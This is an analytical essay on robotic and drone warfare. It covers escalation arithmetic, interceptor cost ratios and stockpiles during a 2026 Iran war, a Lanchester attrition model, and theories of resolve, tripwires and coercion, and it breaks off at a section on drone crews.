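1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a crisis involving crewed aircraft would produce one incident with a 40 per cent chance of escalating. Using drones instead would produce ten incidents, each with a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one escalates is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, so the crisis is more likely to escalate even though each incident is only a quarter as likely to. With four incidents the chance would be 34 per cent, and with five it would be 41 per cent, so in this example drones make the crisis safer only if they cause no more than four incidents.

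In real conflicts, one incident affects the risk of the next. Later shootdowns may carry less risk if two governments learn from the first few that neither wants a war, but the risk rises if they lose patience. If the first loss has a 2 per cent chance of escalating, the second 4 per cent, and so on up to 20 per cent for the tenth, the chance of at least one escalation is 69 per cent. A researcher who studied only the first loss and assumed the other nine carried the same risk would estimate 18 per cent.

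Treating the share of survey respondents who favour an action as the chance that a government takes it gives a rough estimate of how the two effects combine. On Lin-Greenberg's figures for officers, defenders would shoot down 513 of every 1,000 intruding drones, and the owners would answer 21 per cent of those losses with air strikes, or 108 strikes. Defenders would shoot down only 103 of every 1,000 crewed aircraft. Even if every pilot died and the owners answered 57 per cent of those losses with air strikes, there would be 59 strikes. On these estimates, an intrusion by a drone is nearly twice as likely to end in an air strike as one by a crewed aircraft.

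CNAS's survey of Americans suggests the opposite. In that survey, 72 per cent said they would shoot down a drone in disputed territory, and 45 per cent said they would shoot down a crewed aircraft. Combining these figures with the shares who would escalate after a loss gives an estimated 166 escalations per 1,000 drone flights and 288 per 1,000 crewed flights. Neither survey's estimate deserves much confidence, because the two surveys described different situations and asked about different kinds of retaliation, and the officer groups were small. Even if the more favourable estimate is right, a government that replaced every four crewed flights with seven drone flights would lose the whole benefit.

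## What do cost-exchange ratios show, and what do they leave out?

Shooting down a drone may not provoke retaliation, but it still costs money. The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other spends to stop it. People usually cite it to argue that cheap drones will exhaust defenders who use missiles against them.

The standard example is the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies to a preset target and explodes on it. It costs Iran roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026). The newest missile for the American Patriot air-defence system, the PAC-3 MSE, costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026), which summarises CSIS estimates. Military protocol calls for at least two missiles per target, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*. By contrast,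 the Merops, an interceptor drone that Ukraine uses against Shaheds, costs less than $20,000, as Small Wars Journal reported in March 2026.

| Defence against one Shahed | Cost | Ratio if the Shahed costs $50,000 | Ratio if it costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Patriot missile | $3.9 million | 78 to 1 | 195 to 1 |
| Two Patriot missiles | $7.8 million | 156 to 1 | 390 to 1 |
| One interceptor drone | Up to $20,000 | 0.4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
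| Three interceptor drones | Up to $60,000 | 1.2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The defender's choice of weapon clearly affects the cost ratio more than the exact price of the Shahed does. Arthur Erickson, who runs the Texan drone maker Hylio, put the ratio at 10 to 1 at best and perhaps 60 or 70 to 1, according to The News. His lower figure only makes sense if the interceptor is much cheaper than a Patriot.

Either side can also attack cheaply. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States copied Iran's Shahed drone and used its own version against Iran.

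Dollar prices are an awkward way to compare costs in two economies. Phenomenal World (2026) notes that the Shahed probably contains few imported parts, so its dollar price depends on an exchange rate that barely reflects the effort of building it. It suggests comparing the drone with other goods made in Iranian factories. $3.9 million is also a smaller burden for a country whose president has requested a $1.5 trillion defence budget than for almost any other country.

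### When a bad ratio is worth paying

The ratio compares two weapons and leaves out whatever the drone was about to hit. Suppose a shot costs d and stops the drone with probability k, and that the drone would otherwise do damage worth V on average. The shot pays for itself if:

kV > d

Early in the Iran war the United Arab Emirates reported interception rates above 90 per cent, according to Business Standard's *Iran's Missile Math*. If a single Patriot stops a drone nine times in ten, firing it is worthwhile whenever V is more than about $4.3 million. Against a drone that would otherwise destroy a $50 million radar, a $3.9 million shot prevents $45 million in damage on average, even though the shot costs at least 78 times as much as the drone. The formula leaves out the Shahed's price because the attacker has already spent that money.

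V can be much lower than the value of the target. Russia mixes decoys into its raids on Ukraine, and if half the drones in a raid are decoys that the defender cannot tell from real ones, V is halved. If a drone is heading for an empty field, V is zero. But V also includes lives. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at an operations centre in Kuwait the day after the war began, according to Noon Post's *Drones* (2026).

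The formula also shows why firing two missiles at each target can be wasteful. If the two succeed or fail independently, the second matters only when the first misses, so it raises the chance of a kill from 90 to 99 per cent. Those 9 points justify spending another $3.9 million only if V is above $43 million. A ballistic missile aimed at a city could easily do that much damage, but most Shaheds could not.

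A missile's purchase price understates the cost of firing it if the defender cannot replace it in time. A Patriot fired at a Shahed today cannot be used against a ballistic missile next month, and few other weapons can stop a ballistic missile. Suppose the defender expects to run out of Patriots, and that each of the last ones would have an 80 per cent chance of preventing $100 million of damage. Each Patriot is then worth $80 million to the defender, who should let a Shahed through unless it threatens damage of about $89 million or more.

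### Stocks run out before money does

Building 2,000 Shaheds at $50,000 each would cost Iran $100 million. Firing one Patriot missile at each would cost $7.8 billion, about half a per cent of the requested American defence budget. But it would take 2,000 missiles, and the United States had about 2,330 of this type when the war began.

Iran fired more than 2,000 one-way drones in the first days, according to The News. The defenders cannot have used Patriots against most of them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) reports that the whole coalition fired at least 1,700 Patriots in five weeks. At two per target, that is enough for 850 targets, many of which were ballistic missiles.

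How long a stock lasts depends on its size (S), monthly use (u) and monthly production (p):

months until empty = S/(u − p)

In a short war, a defender gains far more from using fewer interceptors than from increasing production. For example, a defender that has 1,000 interceptors, uses 400 a month and builds 50 loses a net 350 a month, so it will run out in 2.9 months. Doubling production to 100 a month extends this to 3.3 months, while halving use extends it to 6.7.

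CSIS estimated how many main interceptors the United States fired in the 39 days of fighting before the April 2026 ceasefire. These include THAAD, a longer-range land-based system, and the SM-3 and SM-6, which are fired from ships.

| Interceptor | Price | Stock before the war | Fired in 39 days | Years from order to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.9 million | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | About 3.5 |
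| THAAD | $15.5 million | 360 | 190–290 | About 4.5 |
| SM-3 | $28.7 million | 410 | 130–250 | About 5.5 |
| SM-6 | $5.3 million | 1,160 | 190–370 | About 4.5 |

The ranges are wide because the Pentagon keeps its inventories secret, and even the starting stocks are uncertain. By August, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) put the pre-war THAAD stock at 452, a quarter more than CSIS's earlier figure.

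On these estimates, American forces fired more than 31 Patriots a day. Cancian and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* reports that Lockheed Martin makes about 650 a year and that half go to other countries. At that rate of fire, a month's output for all customers would have lasted less than two days, and the American half less than one. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) gives a production figure of only 183 a year, which would widen the gap.

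Cancian and Park argue that time, rather than money, is the problem today. Lockheed plans to build 2,000 Patriot missiles a year, and in July the US Army awarded it a contract worth up to $58.6 billion, according to Army Times (2026). But the 3,203 missiles in the army's 2027 budget request will not start arriving until May 2029.

Fighting resumed in the summer, and by late July the United States may have had as few as 759 Patriots left. By November it had used about two-thirds of its pre-war Patriots and half its THAADs, mainly against Iranian missile attacks, according to NEWSru.co.il's *CSIS* (2026). So comparing the cost of a Patriot with that of a Shahed probably describes only a minority of the interceptors fired. The United States ran short mainly because it had to stop ballistic missiles, and CSIS finds that it has no good alternative to these two systems for doing so.

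The shortage spread well beyond the Gulf. An AP report in August, published by Gulf News as *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says*, described American Patriot stocks in Europe as "beyond critical". Ukraine has received about 600 Patriot missiles since 2022 and reportedly has few left.

### Switching to cheaper weapons

Defenders can often improve a bad cost-exchange ratio with practice. When the US Navy began shooting down Houthi drones and missiles over the Red Sea under President Biden, it used hundreds of Standard Missiles. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* reports that the Navy fired fewer as crews got better at using cheaper weapons from ships and aircraft.

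Ukraine's mobile gun teams and interceptor drones now stop most slow drones, but ballistic missiles still get through, according to *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how quickly the interceptors spread. Ukrainian crews flew nearly 55 per cent more interceptor missions in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in a single week in May, then noticeably reduced its attacks.

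Russia responded with a jet-powered Shahed that most interceptors could not catch. Russia launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. In November, Ukraine's prime minister expected as many as 6,500 that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). In the last full week of November, Ukraine said it had shot down 77 per cent of the jets and stopped 91 per cent of other drones. Euromaidan Press counted 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones that got past the defences (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

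Those figures imply about 1,100 jet launches in the week, or some 4,800 a month at that rate. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that on 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the share shot down at about 80 per cent. He called the other 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation for us". With 80 per cent shot down instead of 77, about an eighth fewer drones get through, but Russia could offset that by launching 15 per cent more.

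Production figures are less certain for the drones than for Patriots. Phenomenal World cites an estimate that Russia's main drone plant, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, makes between 18,540 and 24,460 a year, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 a month. That is 29 to 38 drones for every Patriot that Lockheed builds. The Armed Forces of Ukraine reported stopping more than 4,800 Shahed-type drones in October alone (*Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*), so Russian output must have been higher by the autumn, unless Russia was running down a large stockpile. Harasym and colleagues also report rapid construction at Alabuga during the year.

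Russia plans to make up to 3,000 jet drones a month, according to УНН's *Украина перехватывает до 99% российских ударных дронов, но враг готовит новую угрозу*. That is hard to reconcile with 4,800 launches a month. Either Russia had stockpiled jet drones for a winter campaign or its factories were already making more than the reported target.

### Why a shortage can make a war escalate

If a defender cannot build interceptors fast enough, it can use fewer by destroying the enemy's weapons on the ground. Suppose each enemy launcher fires a missile every other day and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. The defender then uses an average of one interceptor a day for each launcher. Destroying 100 launchers on day 5 instead of day 25 saves 2,000 interceptors, nearly as many Patriots as the United States had when the war began.

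The arithmetic favours striking an opponent's missiles at the start of a war, before either government has had much time to learn what the other wants. An opponent who expects such strikes has reason to fire its missiles before it loses them. It also has reason to attack the defender's radars. The United States has received only 13 THAAD radars, and THAAD interceptors are useless without one, however many are left.

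Attackers run short of weapons too. NEWSru.co.il reported that American forces were already moving from long-range missiles to cheaper, shorter-range weapons by the fifth day of the war, and that by the fourteenth day long-range weapons made up less than 1 per cent of what they used. Aircraft can drop cheap bombs safely only after air defences have been suppressed, so an attacker with few long-range missiles has its own reason to strike heavily at the start.

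The events of March are consistent with this reasoning but don't prove it. Iran went from 300 launch platforms on 3 March to 160 on 11 March, according to Noon Post, and the defenders fired most heavily in the first week. But the United States and Israel would surely have hunted launchers even with full stocks of interceptors, because destroying launchers also protected people.

A munitions shortage can also discourage a government from escalating. On 25 July *The New York Times* reported that President Trump had shelved plans to escalate against Iran, partly because interceptors were running low. Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) cites both this report and a reply from Dustin Walker of the American Enterprise Institute, who disputes that munitions alone were driving policy. Four days after the report, Trump promised to hit Iran "hard" in response to another attack. Low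 stocks may have limited the size of the American operation, but they did not stop the fighting.

The shortage of interceptors did not prevent the Iran war. Two months before the war began, General Randy George, then head of the US Army, warned that the shortage would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. In August, analysts still thought the United States could escalate to full-scale war if it wanted to, according to ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026).

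The larger danger may come from countries outside the war. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, called this a "dangerous moment" because rivals may doubt that the United States can deter them. If they think American stocks will recover around 2030, they might prefer to act before then. A more sceptical analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists four uncertainties that matter more than inventories, starting with who strikes first and how well the strike works. This makes low stocks somewhat less worrying, but a potential aggressor could see it as a reason to strike first.

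### A model of two robot armies

Interceptors are one case of a race between production and loss, and two robotic forces at the front would be in a similar race. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for attrition in battle during the First World War. In his aimed-fire version, every shooter can always find a target, so an army's losses depend on how many shooters the enemy has. Adding factories to the model gives:

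dA/dt = P_A − 0.1B

dB/dt = P_B − 0.1A

A and B are the numbers of machines in the two armies, P_A and P_B are the numbers their factories build each month, and t is time in months. The 0.1 means that ten machines destroy one enemy machine a month. All the numbers are invented, and the model contains no people.

If both armies have 1,000 machines and build 100 a month, each loses exactly what it builds, and the war goes on forever. Now let A build 110 a month. The easiest way to solve the equations is to follow the total number of machines, S = A + B, and the gap between the armies, D = A − B. Adding the two equations gives the change in the total, and subtracting them gives the change in the gap:

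dS/dt = 210 − 0.1S

dD/dt = 10 + 0.1D

The total drifts from 2,000 towards 2,100 and stays there. The gap behaves quite differently, because the wider it is, the faster it grows. With S at 2,000 and D at zero to begin with, the solutions are:

S = 2,100 − 100e^(−0.1t)

D = 100(e^(0.1t) − 1)

Army B is half of S − D, so:

B = 1,100 − 50(e^(0.1t) + e^(−0.1t))

B reaches zero when the sum in brackets equals 22. By then e^(−0.1t) is about 0.05, so e^(0.1t) is about 21.95, and t is 10 × ln 21.95, or about 31 months.

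| Month | Army A | Army B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1,064 | 981 |
| 12 | 1,151 | 919 |
| 18 | 1,294 | 789 |
| 24 | 1,547 | 544 |
| 31 | 2,095 | 0 |

After a year, B's force is only 8 per cent smaller than at the start, and its generals might still think they were holding their own. But the force shrinks more in the last seven months than in the first two years. Over the whole war, A loses about 2,300 machines and B about 4,100, all because of a 10 per cent difference in output.

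In general, the gap D changes at the rate dD/dt = (P_A − P_B) + 0.1D, and once that rate is positive it stays positive. A therefore wins if A + 10P_A is larger than B + 10P_B. In this model, the capacity to build one more machine a month is worth as much as ten more machines at the front.

### Why Ukraine's front has not followed the model

Russia and Ukraine have been destroying each other's machines for years, and neither army has collapsed in this way. The model's least realistic assumption is aimed fire, because machines and soldiers in Ukraine spend most of their time hidden, and a drone has to find a target before it can hit it. Lanchester had another version for shooters who cannot pick out targets, where losses depend on the number of shooters multiplied by the number of targets. Suppose both armies again start with 1,000 machines and at first lose 100 a month, and A still builds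 110 a month to B's 100. After 31 months, B has about 880 machines left and A has about 1,190. B never runs out completely, because its machines get harder to find as their number falls.

Jamming and new designs keep changing the number of enemy machines that each machine destroys a month, which the model fixes at 0.1. If B raised its rate to 0.11, it would exactly cancel A's advantage in output. Such improvements are common. Ukraine had the advantage against Russian long-range drones in May 2026 and was losing it by July. Neither side in this war has kept a technical lead for close to the two years that A needs in the model.

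The equations also treat attack and defence alike, but an attacker has to leave cover, as the 28 robots near Lyman did in November. If the side with more machines attacks, it may lose its whole surplus crossing a few kilometres.

Output also depends on other countries. Russia gets drone components and raw materials from China, and Ukraine gets Patriots from the United States. When the Iran war began, European officials worried that American demand would slow Patriot deliveries, according to Small Wars Journal. In the model, a US decision about a different war would have changed P_B by slowing those deliveries.

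Finally, people may run out before machines do, and extra robots do not help much if nobody is free to steer them.

### Where output decides, factories become targets

The model describes Ukraine poorly, but it isolates a reason to attack factories. By the rule above, destroying a plant that builds 20 machines a month is worth as much as destroying 200 machines at the front, or a fifth of either side's starting army. Russia and Ukraine already attack each other's arms plants, though their front is far from robotic.

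In the model, B can reverse the outcome at the start of the war by cutting A's output by just over 10 machines a month. After a year, B has to cut A's output by more than 33 a month, and after two years B would narrowly lose even if it destroyed all of A's factories. The weaker side therefore has most to gain from striking factories early, while its own army is almost intact and the front looks calm. If A understands this, it has a reason to hit B's missiles and long-range drones first.

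Factories are usually far behind the front, often in cities, and the people inside are mostly civilians. Attacking one could easily cross a threshold that months of fighting between machines had not. Two governments that had kept their soldiers out of danger might start killing each other's workers because their machines at the front were evenly matched.

The temptation to bomb factories depends on how the industry is organised. If Ukraine's 200 or so makers of ground robots were all the same size, each would account for about half a per cent of output, and bombing one would achieve almost nothing. A plant like Alabuga, which builds well over a thousand drones a month, is a far more attractive target. Spreading production across many small workshops would probably raise costs, and so look worse in a comparison of prices alone, but it would also give the enemy less reason to bomb a city.

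Dispersing factories at home does not protect suppliers abroad. If a robotic force depends on engines, chips or interceptors from a country that is not fighting, its enemy may be unable to bomb the most important factories without bringing that country into the war.

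## If only machines are at risk, what makes either side give in?

A government that has lost its robots can build or buy more, even if the enemy has bombed some of its factories. Destroying machines therefore ends a war only if the losing government decides to stop, or if it can no longer keep the enemy from taking what they are fighting over. Gartzke doubts that losing machines would often persuade a government to stop, and he bases his theory of robotic war on that doubt.

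### Why machine losses might settle little

Gartzke starts from the bargaining model, in which uncertainty can lead to war. Fighting reduces that uncertainty because battles show who is stronger, and a government that keeps accepting losses shows how much it values what is at stake. Once both sides expect about the same result from further fighting, they can agree on terms. Most wars end this way, before either army is helpless.

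A battle between robots still shows whose machines are better. It reveals much less about resolve, because governments buy robots to keep their losses bearable. To prove its resolve, a government has to risk something it values highly, which in rich societies usually means people. By contrast, the simulated war between the planets in *Star Trek* shows how many deaths each will tolerate, but not which would win a real battle.

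Governments can also estimate fairly well what each other's machines are worth. Gartzke reasons that if they stood to lose only machines, they could predict their losses and settle without fighting. If they fight anyway, they probably disagree about something else, such as how much each wants what they are fighting over or how many deaths it would accept, and they learn little about that from a battle between robots.

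Even if one robot army destroys the other, the defeated government can refuse the winner's terms while it looks for allies and builds new robots, perhaps better ones. The winner must then offer generous terms or attack something the loser values more than its robots. The loser may also look for other targets, since it has done badly against robots. Gartzke expects at least one side to expand its attacks to factories and eventually to people.

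This is why he predicts more frequent but less decisive wars, which he also expects to last a long time. He is less consistent about frequency. In another passage he predicts that automation will mainly change where wars happen, because states that cannot hope to beat a robot army will concede, while states that have one will use force in places they used to ignore.

### Do human losses settle more?

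Gartzke's examples show that material losses can fail to end a war, but they don't show that deaths would have ended it. In 1991 American and allied aircraft bombed Iraq for weeks without persuading Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait. By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy and much of its industry, and was still preparing to resist an invasion. Gartzke credits the two atomic bombs with persuading its leaders to surrender. But American bombers had already killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night that March, and Japan fought on for five more months. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two atomic bombs, and historians still dispute how much that contributed to the surrender.

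He also contrasts short wars that leave a dispute simmering with bloodier ones such as the Iran-Iraq war, which lasted eight years, killed hundreds of thousands of people and ended close to where it began. Russia and Ukraine have likewise kept fighting despite enormous casualties. Heavy losses can show each government that the other is determined without giving either a reason to stop.

Deaths also matter because soldiers often stop fighting before their government does. Salinas (2024), an American army officer, points out in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* that units usually surrender or retreat long before they are physically unable to resist. He expects autonomous weapons to routinely fight to the last machine. He also thinks states without casualties may be able to fight for longer, because nobody will protest to bring "our machines" home.

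A general can still withdraw robots that are worth saving, and one who loses ten for every enemy machine destroyed has a strong case for giving in. But he has to persuade ministers who are under little pressure from the public. That pressure may be even weaker in autocracies, where Gartzke expects robots to make it easier for rulers to suppress their own people.

### When losing machines is enough

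Gartzke accepts that a government may make modest concessions after losing its robots if it didn't care much about what was at stake. He also accepts that some machines may be too valuable to risk. Britain and Germany kept their battle fleets in port for most of the First World War for this reason. If robot forces became as valuable, governments might hold them back and send soldiers instead, or not fight at all.

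A robot is also worth more than its purchase price to a state that depends on it for defence. Once the robots are gone, the enemy can advance. A government may therefore give in because of what it expects to lose next, even if it could easily afford the machines it has already lost.

An army can take a province even if the other side never agrees to give it up. Bombing did not get Saddam Hussein to agree to leave Kuwait, but coalition ground forces then drove his army out in about four days. A robot army that could take and hold ground could settle a territorial war the same way, even if the fighting revealed little about either side's resolve.

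Taking ground still requires people, as Ukraine's offensives have shown. Ukrainian forces prefer to lead with armed ground robots because anyone who fires for long from outside a prepared position is easy to hit, according to the analyst Jack Watling in Defense One (2025). But the soldiers who follow are exposed just as the ground is about to change hands, so the defender can again inflict human casualties.

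Gartzke thinks robots could eventually occupy territory too. Controlling a hostile population has always taken a lot of people, and he notes that heavy bombers and submarines are "pretty poor at crowd control." He believes the cost of that labour helped end European colonialism and led powerful states to rely on local dictators instead. Cheap ground robots could do routine patrols while their operators stayed at home. Israel already uses remotely controlled weapons to patrol its borders.

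This prediction is hard to reconcile with his claim that wars between robots would decide little, because a state whose robots can hold a conquered province does not need the loser to agree to anything. But patrolling a border fence is much easier than governing a city. An occupier usually wants people to work, pay taxes and report bomb-makers, and it is hard to see how robot patrols would achieve that. No state has yet tried to occupy a populated territory with robots alone.

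### Troops as tripwires

Resolve also matters before a war, when a government wants to convince a rival that it would fight. Any government can make a threat, so a threat is convincing only if a bluffer would not have made it. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) describes two ways to make a threat convincing. A government can sink costs by paying in advance for something such as a mobilisation, or it can tie its hands by making it painful to back down later, for example by promising in public to fight.

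The cheaper robots are, the less sending them shows that a government is willing to fight. Suppose a successful bluff would win a concession worth $1 billion. A government with no intention of fighting would spend $100 million on sending drones to the border if that made its rival give in. The rival therefore learns little from the drones. It would learn more from a mobilisation that cost over $1 billion, because no bluffer would pay that much.

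Sending soldiers to a place where an attack would kill them does both things at once. The standard example of such a "tripwire" is West Berlin, where about 12,000 Allied troops faced a Soviet army that could easily have overrun them. Schelling asked what these troops could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would force the United States into the war, and that the Soviet Union knew it.

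*The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) disputes the idea that a small garrison deters invasion because its soldiers' deaths would bring their country into the war. Soviet archives indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev planned to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there had no invasion to deter. Soldiers' deaths also do not reliably bring a country into a war. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there in 1983 and 1993.

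Surveys give mixed results. In one by Michael Tomz, people disapproved more of a president who backed down from a threat if 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested more directly whether an attack on troops abroad would increase support for escalation by making people want revenge or worry about their country's reputation. According to *The Truth About Tripwires*, the effects they found were small, confined to certain situations or absent.

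Governments may not even want to commit themselves to fight. Reiter (2025) finds in *Tripwire Force Deployments* that during the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, the United States took steps to make the deaths of its troops less likely because it feared those deaths would draw it into a war.

If soldiers' deaths don't reliably trigger retaliation, the loss of robots should be even less likely to, since Lin-Greenberg's wargames and surveys suggest that governments feel less need to retaliate for a lost machine. But *The Truth About Tripwires* gives a reason robots on a border might still deter an attack. An aggressor may hope to seize territory before help arrives and then dare the other side to take it back. A force strong enough to slow the attack spoils this plan, whether or not anyone would retaliate for its loss. North Korea did not invade the South in 1949, when many American troops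 were there, but did in 1950, when few remained.

NATO is building something like this along its border with Russia. Arab News' *NATO wants 'automated' defenses along borders with Russia* reports that the German general Thomas Lowin described an AI-assisted zone in January 2026. Its sensors would activate drones, ground robots and air defences before the enemy reached an area where traditional combat could take place. People would remain responsible for any decision to use lethal weapons. Another NATO general, Chris Gent, says "it's all about machines taking the risk" in C4ISRNET's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026). *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that the first part, a counter-drone capability, should begin operating in 2027.

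The zone is supposed to reinforce NATO's troops rather than replace them. That seems wise, because robots may delay an invasion but are poor evidence that Americans or Germans would die to reverse it. In a 2016 RAND wargame, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. If the zone slowed such an advance by several days, it could help the Baltic states more than another small battalion would, even if no ally would go to war over the robots alone.

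An autonomous weapon could also remove a government's choice about whether to fire. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that attack any foreign vessel within a set distance. Once the defender has switched them to autonomous mode, an approaching fleet cannot hope that a nervous commander will hold fire. Sacks argues that this works as a tripwire only if the weapons behave predictably and the other side knows what they will do. Even then, the weapons commit the defender only to the first shots. If the fleet destroys the blockade, the defender's government still has to choose whether to go to war.

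### Is a cheap threat more believable?

In *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues almost the opposite of Gartzke. She accepts that sending troops shows a willingness to start a fight, but doubts that it shows a willingness to continue one. Keeping one American service member in Afghanistan cost an estimated $2.1 million a year, and the public tires of casualties. A state with drones can credibly threaten to attack "all day long, with no risk to me". An opponent whose best hope is to outlast its enemy may fear that threat more than an expensive deployment.

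Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers attending the US National Defense University and Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports her conclusion that costly threats may be less credible than theorists assumed. Experienced officers are better respondents than students, but these officers were judging hypothetical threats and had nothing to lose by resisting. Zegart limits her claim to states with armed drones confronting states without them, and she has in mind future drones that can survive in defended airspace. She expects opponents to develop countermeasures.

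Most evidence from real threats concerns force that demands little of the country using it, rather than drones specifically. In *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the United States became worse at coercion as it made war less demanding for itself. She finds that 55 per cent of American threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, objects that these figures cover only 19 threats and that three of the Cold War successes are doubtful. If those three are not counted as successes, the Cold War rate drops to 27 per cent, almost the same as the later rate.

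*Flying to Fail* (Post, 2019) uses a larger sample of 210 cases in which one state tried to compel another to do something. Threats backed by air mobilisations were less likely to succeed than those backed by ships or ground forces. This supports the idea that threats that require little sacrifice suggest weak resolve. But governments may choose aircraft for disputes they care less about, in which case the aircraft would not be the reason the threats failed.

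Sechser's own explanation helps reconcile the two views. He argues that a threat is hard to doubt when carrying it out takes little sacrifice, but that American force has still required too much. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi could believe that the United States would bomb Libya but not occupy it, because President Obama had publicly ruled out ground troops. Similarly, the target of a drone threat can believe that the strikes will continue for years and still refuse to give in, if it can live with them and sees no sign of anything worse to come.

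Whether a threat is believable also depends on whether the target can hit back. As in the bargaining model, Sterbenz and Trager compare what a challenger can expect to win with what the war would cost it. Suppose a challenger with autonomous weapons has a 90 per cent chance of winning a prize worth $1 billion. If it would lose only $200 million in machines, war is worth $700 million to it, and its threat is believable without any tripwire. If the opponent could do $50 billion of damage to the challenger's cities, the same threat would look like a bluff, even with robots waiting at the border, because deploying them would show only that the challenger was willing to lose robots.

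Gartzke expects the weaker side to look for ways to inflict human casualties, because a state that fights with machines shows that it is sensitive to them and may not care much about the war. His example is Somalia, where President Clinton withdrew U.S. troops after the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid's forces killed 18 Americans. Zegart's argument should therefore hold best against an opponent that cannot harm the challenger's people and has something drones can destroy. Gartzke's should hold better between strong states, or against a movement that can strike abroad.

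A believable threat is still not enough to make an opponent give in, because the opponent must also believe that the attacks will stop if it does. Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto find that armed drones make it harder to give that assurance, according to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). They studied counterterrorism, but their point may apply to states as well, since a government that can bomb without risk can also resume bombing after its opponent gives in.

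### An island and a capital

Suppose two states each lose $200 million worth of robots a month in a war over an uninhabited island. Neither can simply take the island, so each has to decide every month whether to continue. If V is the value of the prize, h is the chance that the other side gives up during the month and m is the monthly loss, another month is worth fighting when:

hV > m

A government that values the island at $2 billion should continue only if it thinks the other side has more than a 10 per cent chance of giving up that month. The threshold would be very different in a war over a capital city. All the figures here are invented.

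| Who is deciding, and over what | Value of the prize | Smallest monthly chance worth fighting for |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, over the island | $2 billion | 10% |
| Either state, if its reputation is also at stake | $50 billion | 0.4% |
| The attacker, over the capital | $20 billion | 1% |
| The defender, over its own capital | $2 trillion | 0.01% |

Machine losses alone could end the war over the island. After several months without progress, at least one government would probably put the chance of success below 10 per cent and stop. Each would also have learned how much the other wanted the island, since a state that kept losing $200 million a month for two years would clearly want it more than its rival had thought. The peace might not last, though, because the loser could rebuild its force and would risk little by attacking a garrison of robots.

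Reputation could make even the island hard to give up. Sterbenz and Trager expect states with autonomous weapons to rely more on their reputations to make threats believable, and warn that this can give both sides more reason to fight. If each government thought that backing down would weaken its other territorial claims, it might keep fighting even with only a 0.4 per cent chance of success each month.

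The defender of the capital would fight on even with a one in 10,000 chance of success. To raise that threshold to 10 per cent, as for the island, the attacker would have to destroy $200 billion worth of machines a month. That is more than the requested American defence budget, which comes to $125 billion a month. No plausible loss of machines would make this government hand over its capital, so the attacker would have to take it by force.

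If the attacker's robots broke through, they would reach streets and cellars where infantry still has the advantage, and the defending government would have every reason to arm people to fight there. The attacker would then have to send its own soldiers, besiege the city or bomb it. If the robots failed to break through, the attacker could go home, since its own capital was never in danger. So a war over a capital could end with only machines lost, but probably only if the attacker gave up.

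## Who becomes the target when machines hold the front?

Gartzke predicts that armies facing machines will look elsewhere for people to hurt, because losing machines rarely makes a government give in. A simpler reason to attack people behind the front is to stop the machines, which depend on pilots, mechanics and factories. Killing one pilot can ground many drones. The evidence for this motive is easier to interpret than the evidence for attacks meant to put pressure on a government.

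Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, described that motive in a 2020 Defense One article, *In a Robot War, Kill the Humans*. He expects robotic forces to use many cheap machines, so losing a few will matter little. The people who operate and repair them are much harder to replace because they must be recruited and trained, and the United States was already short of drone pilots. Kallenborn also thinks that the safer soldiers seem, the more their deaths will shock the public. Like Gartzke, he cites the American deaths in Somalia. But those soldiers died in street fighting, so the example does not show how people would react to the death of a pilot they had thought was safe.

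### Drone crews and mechanics

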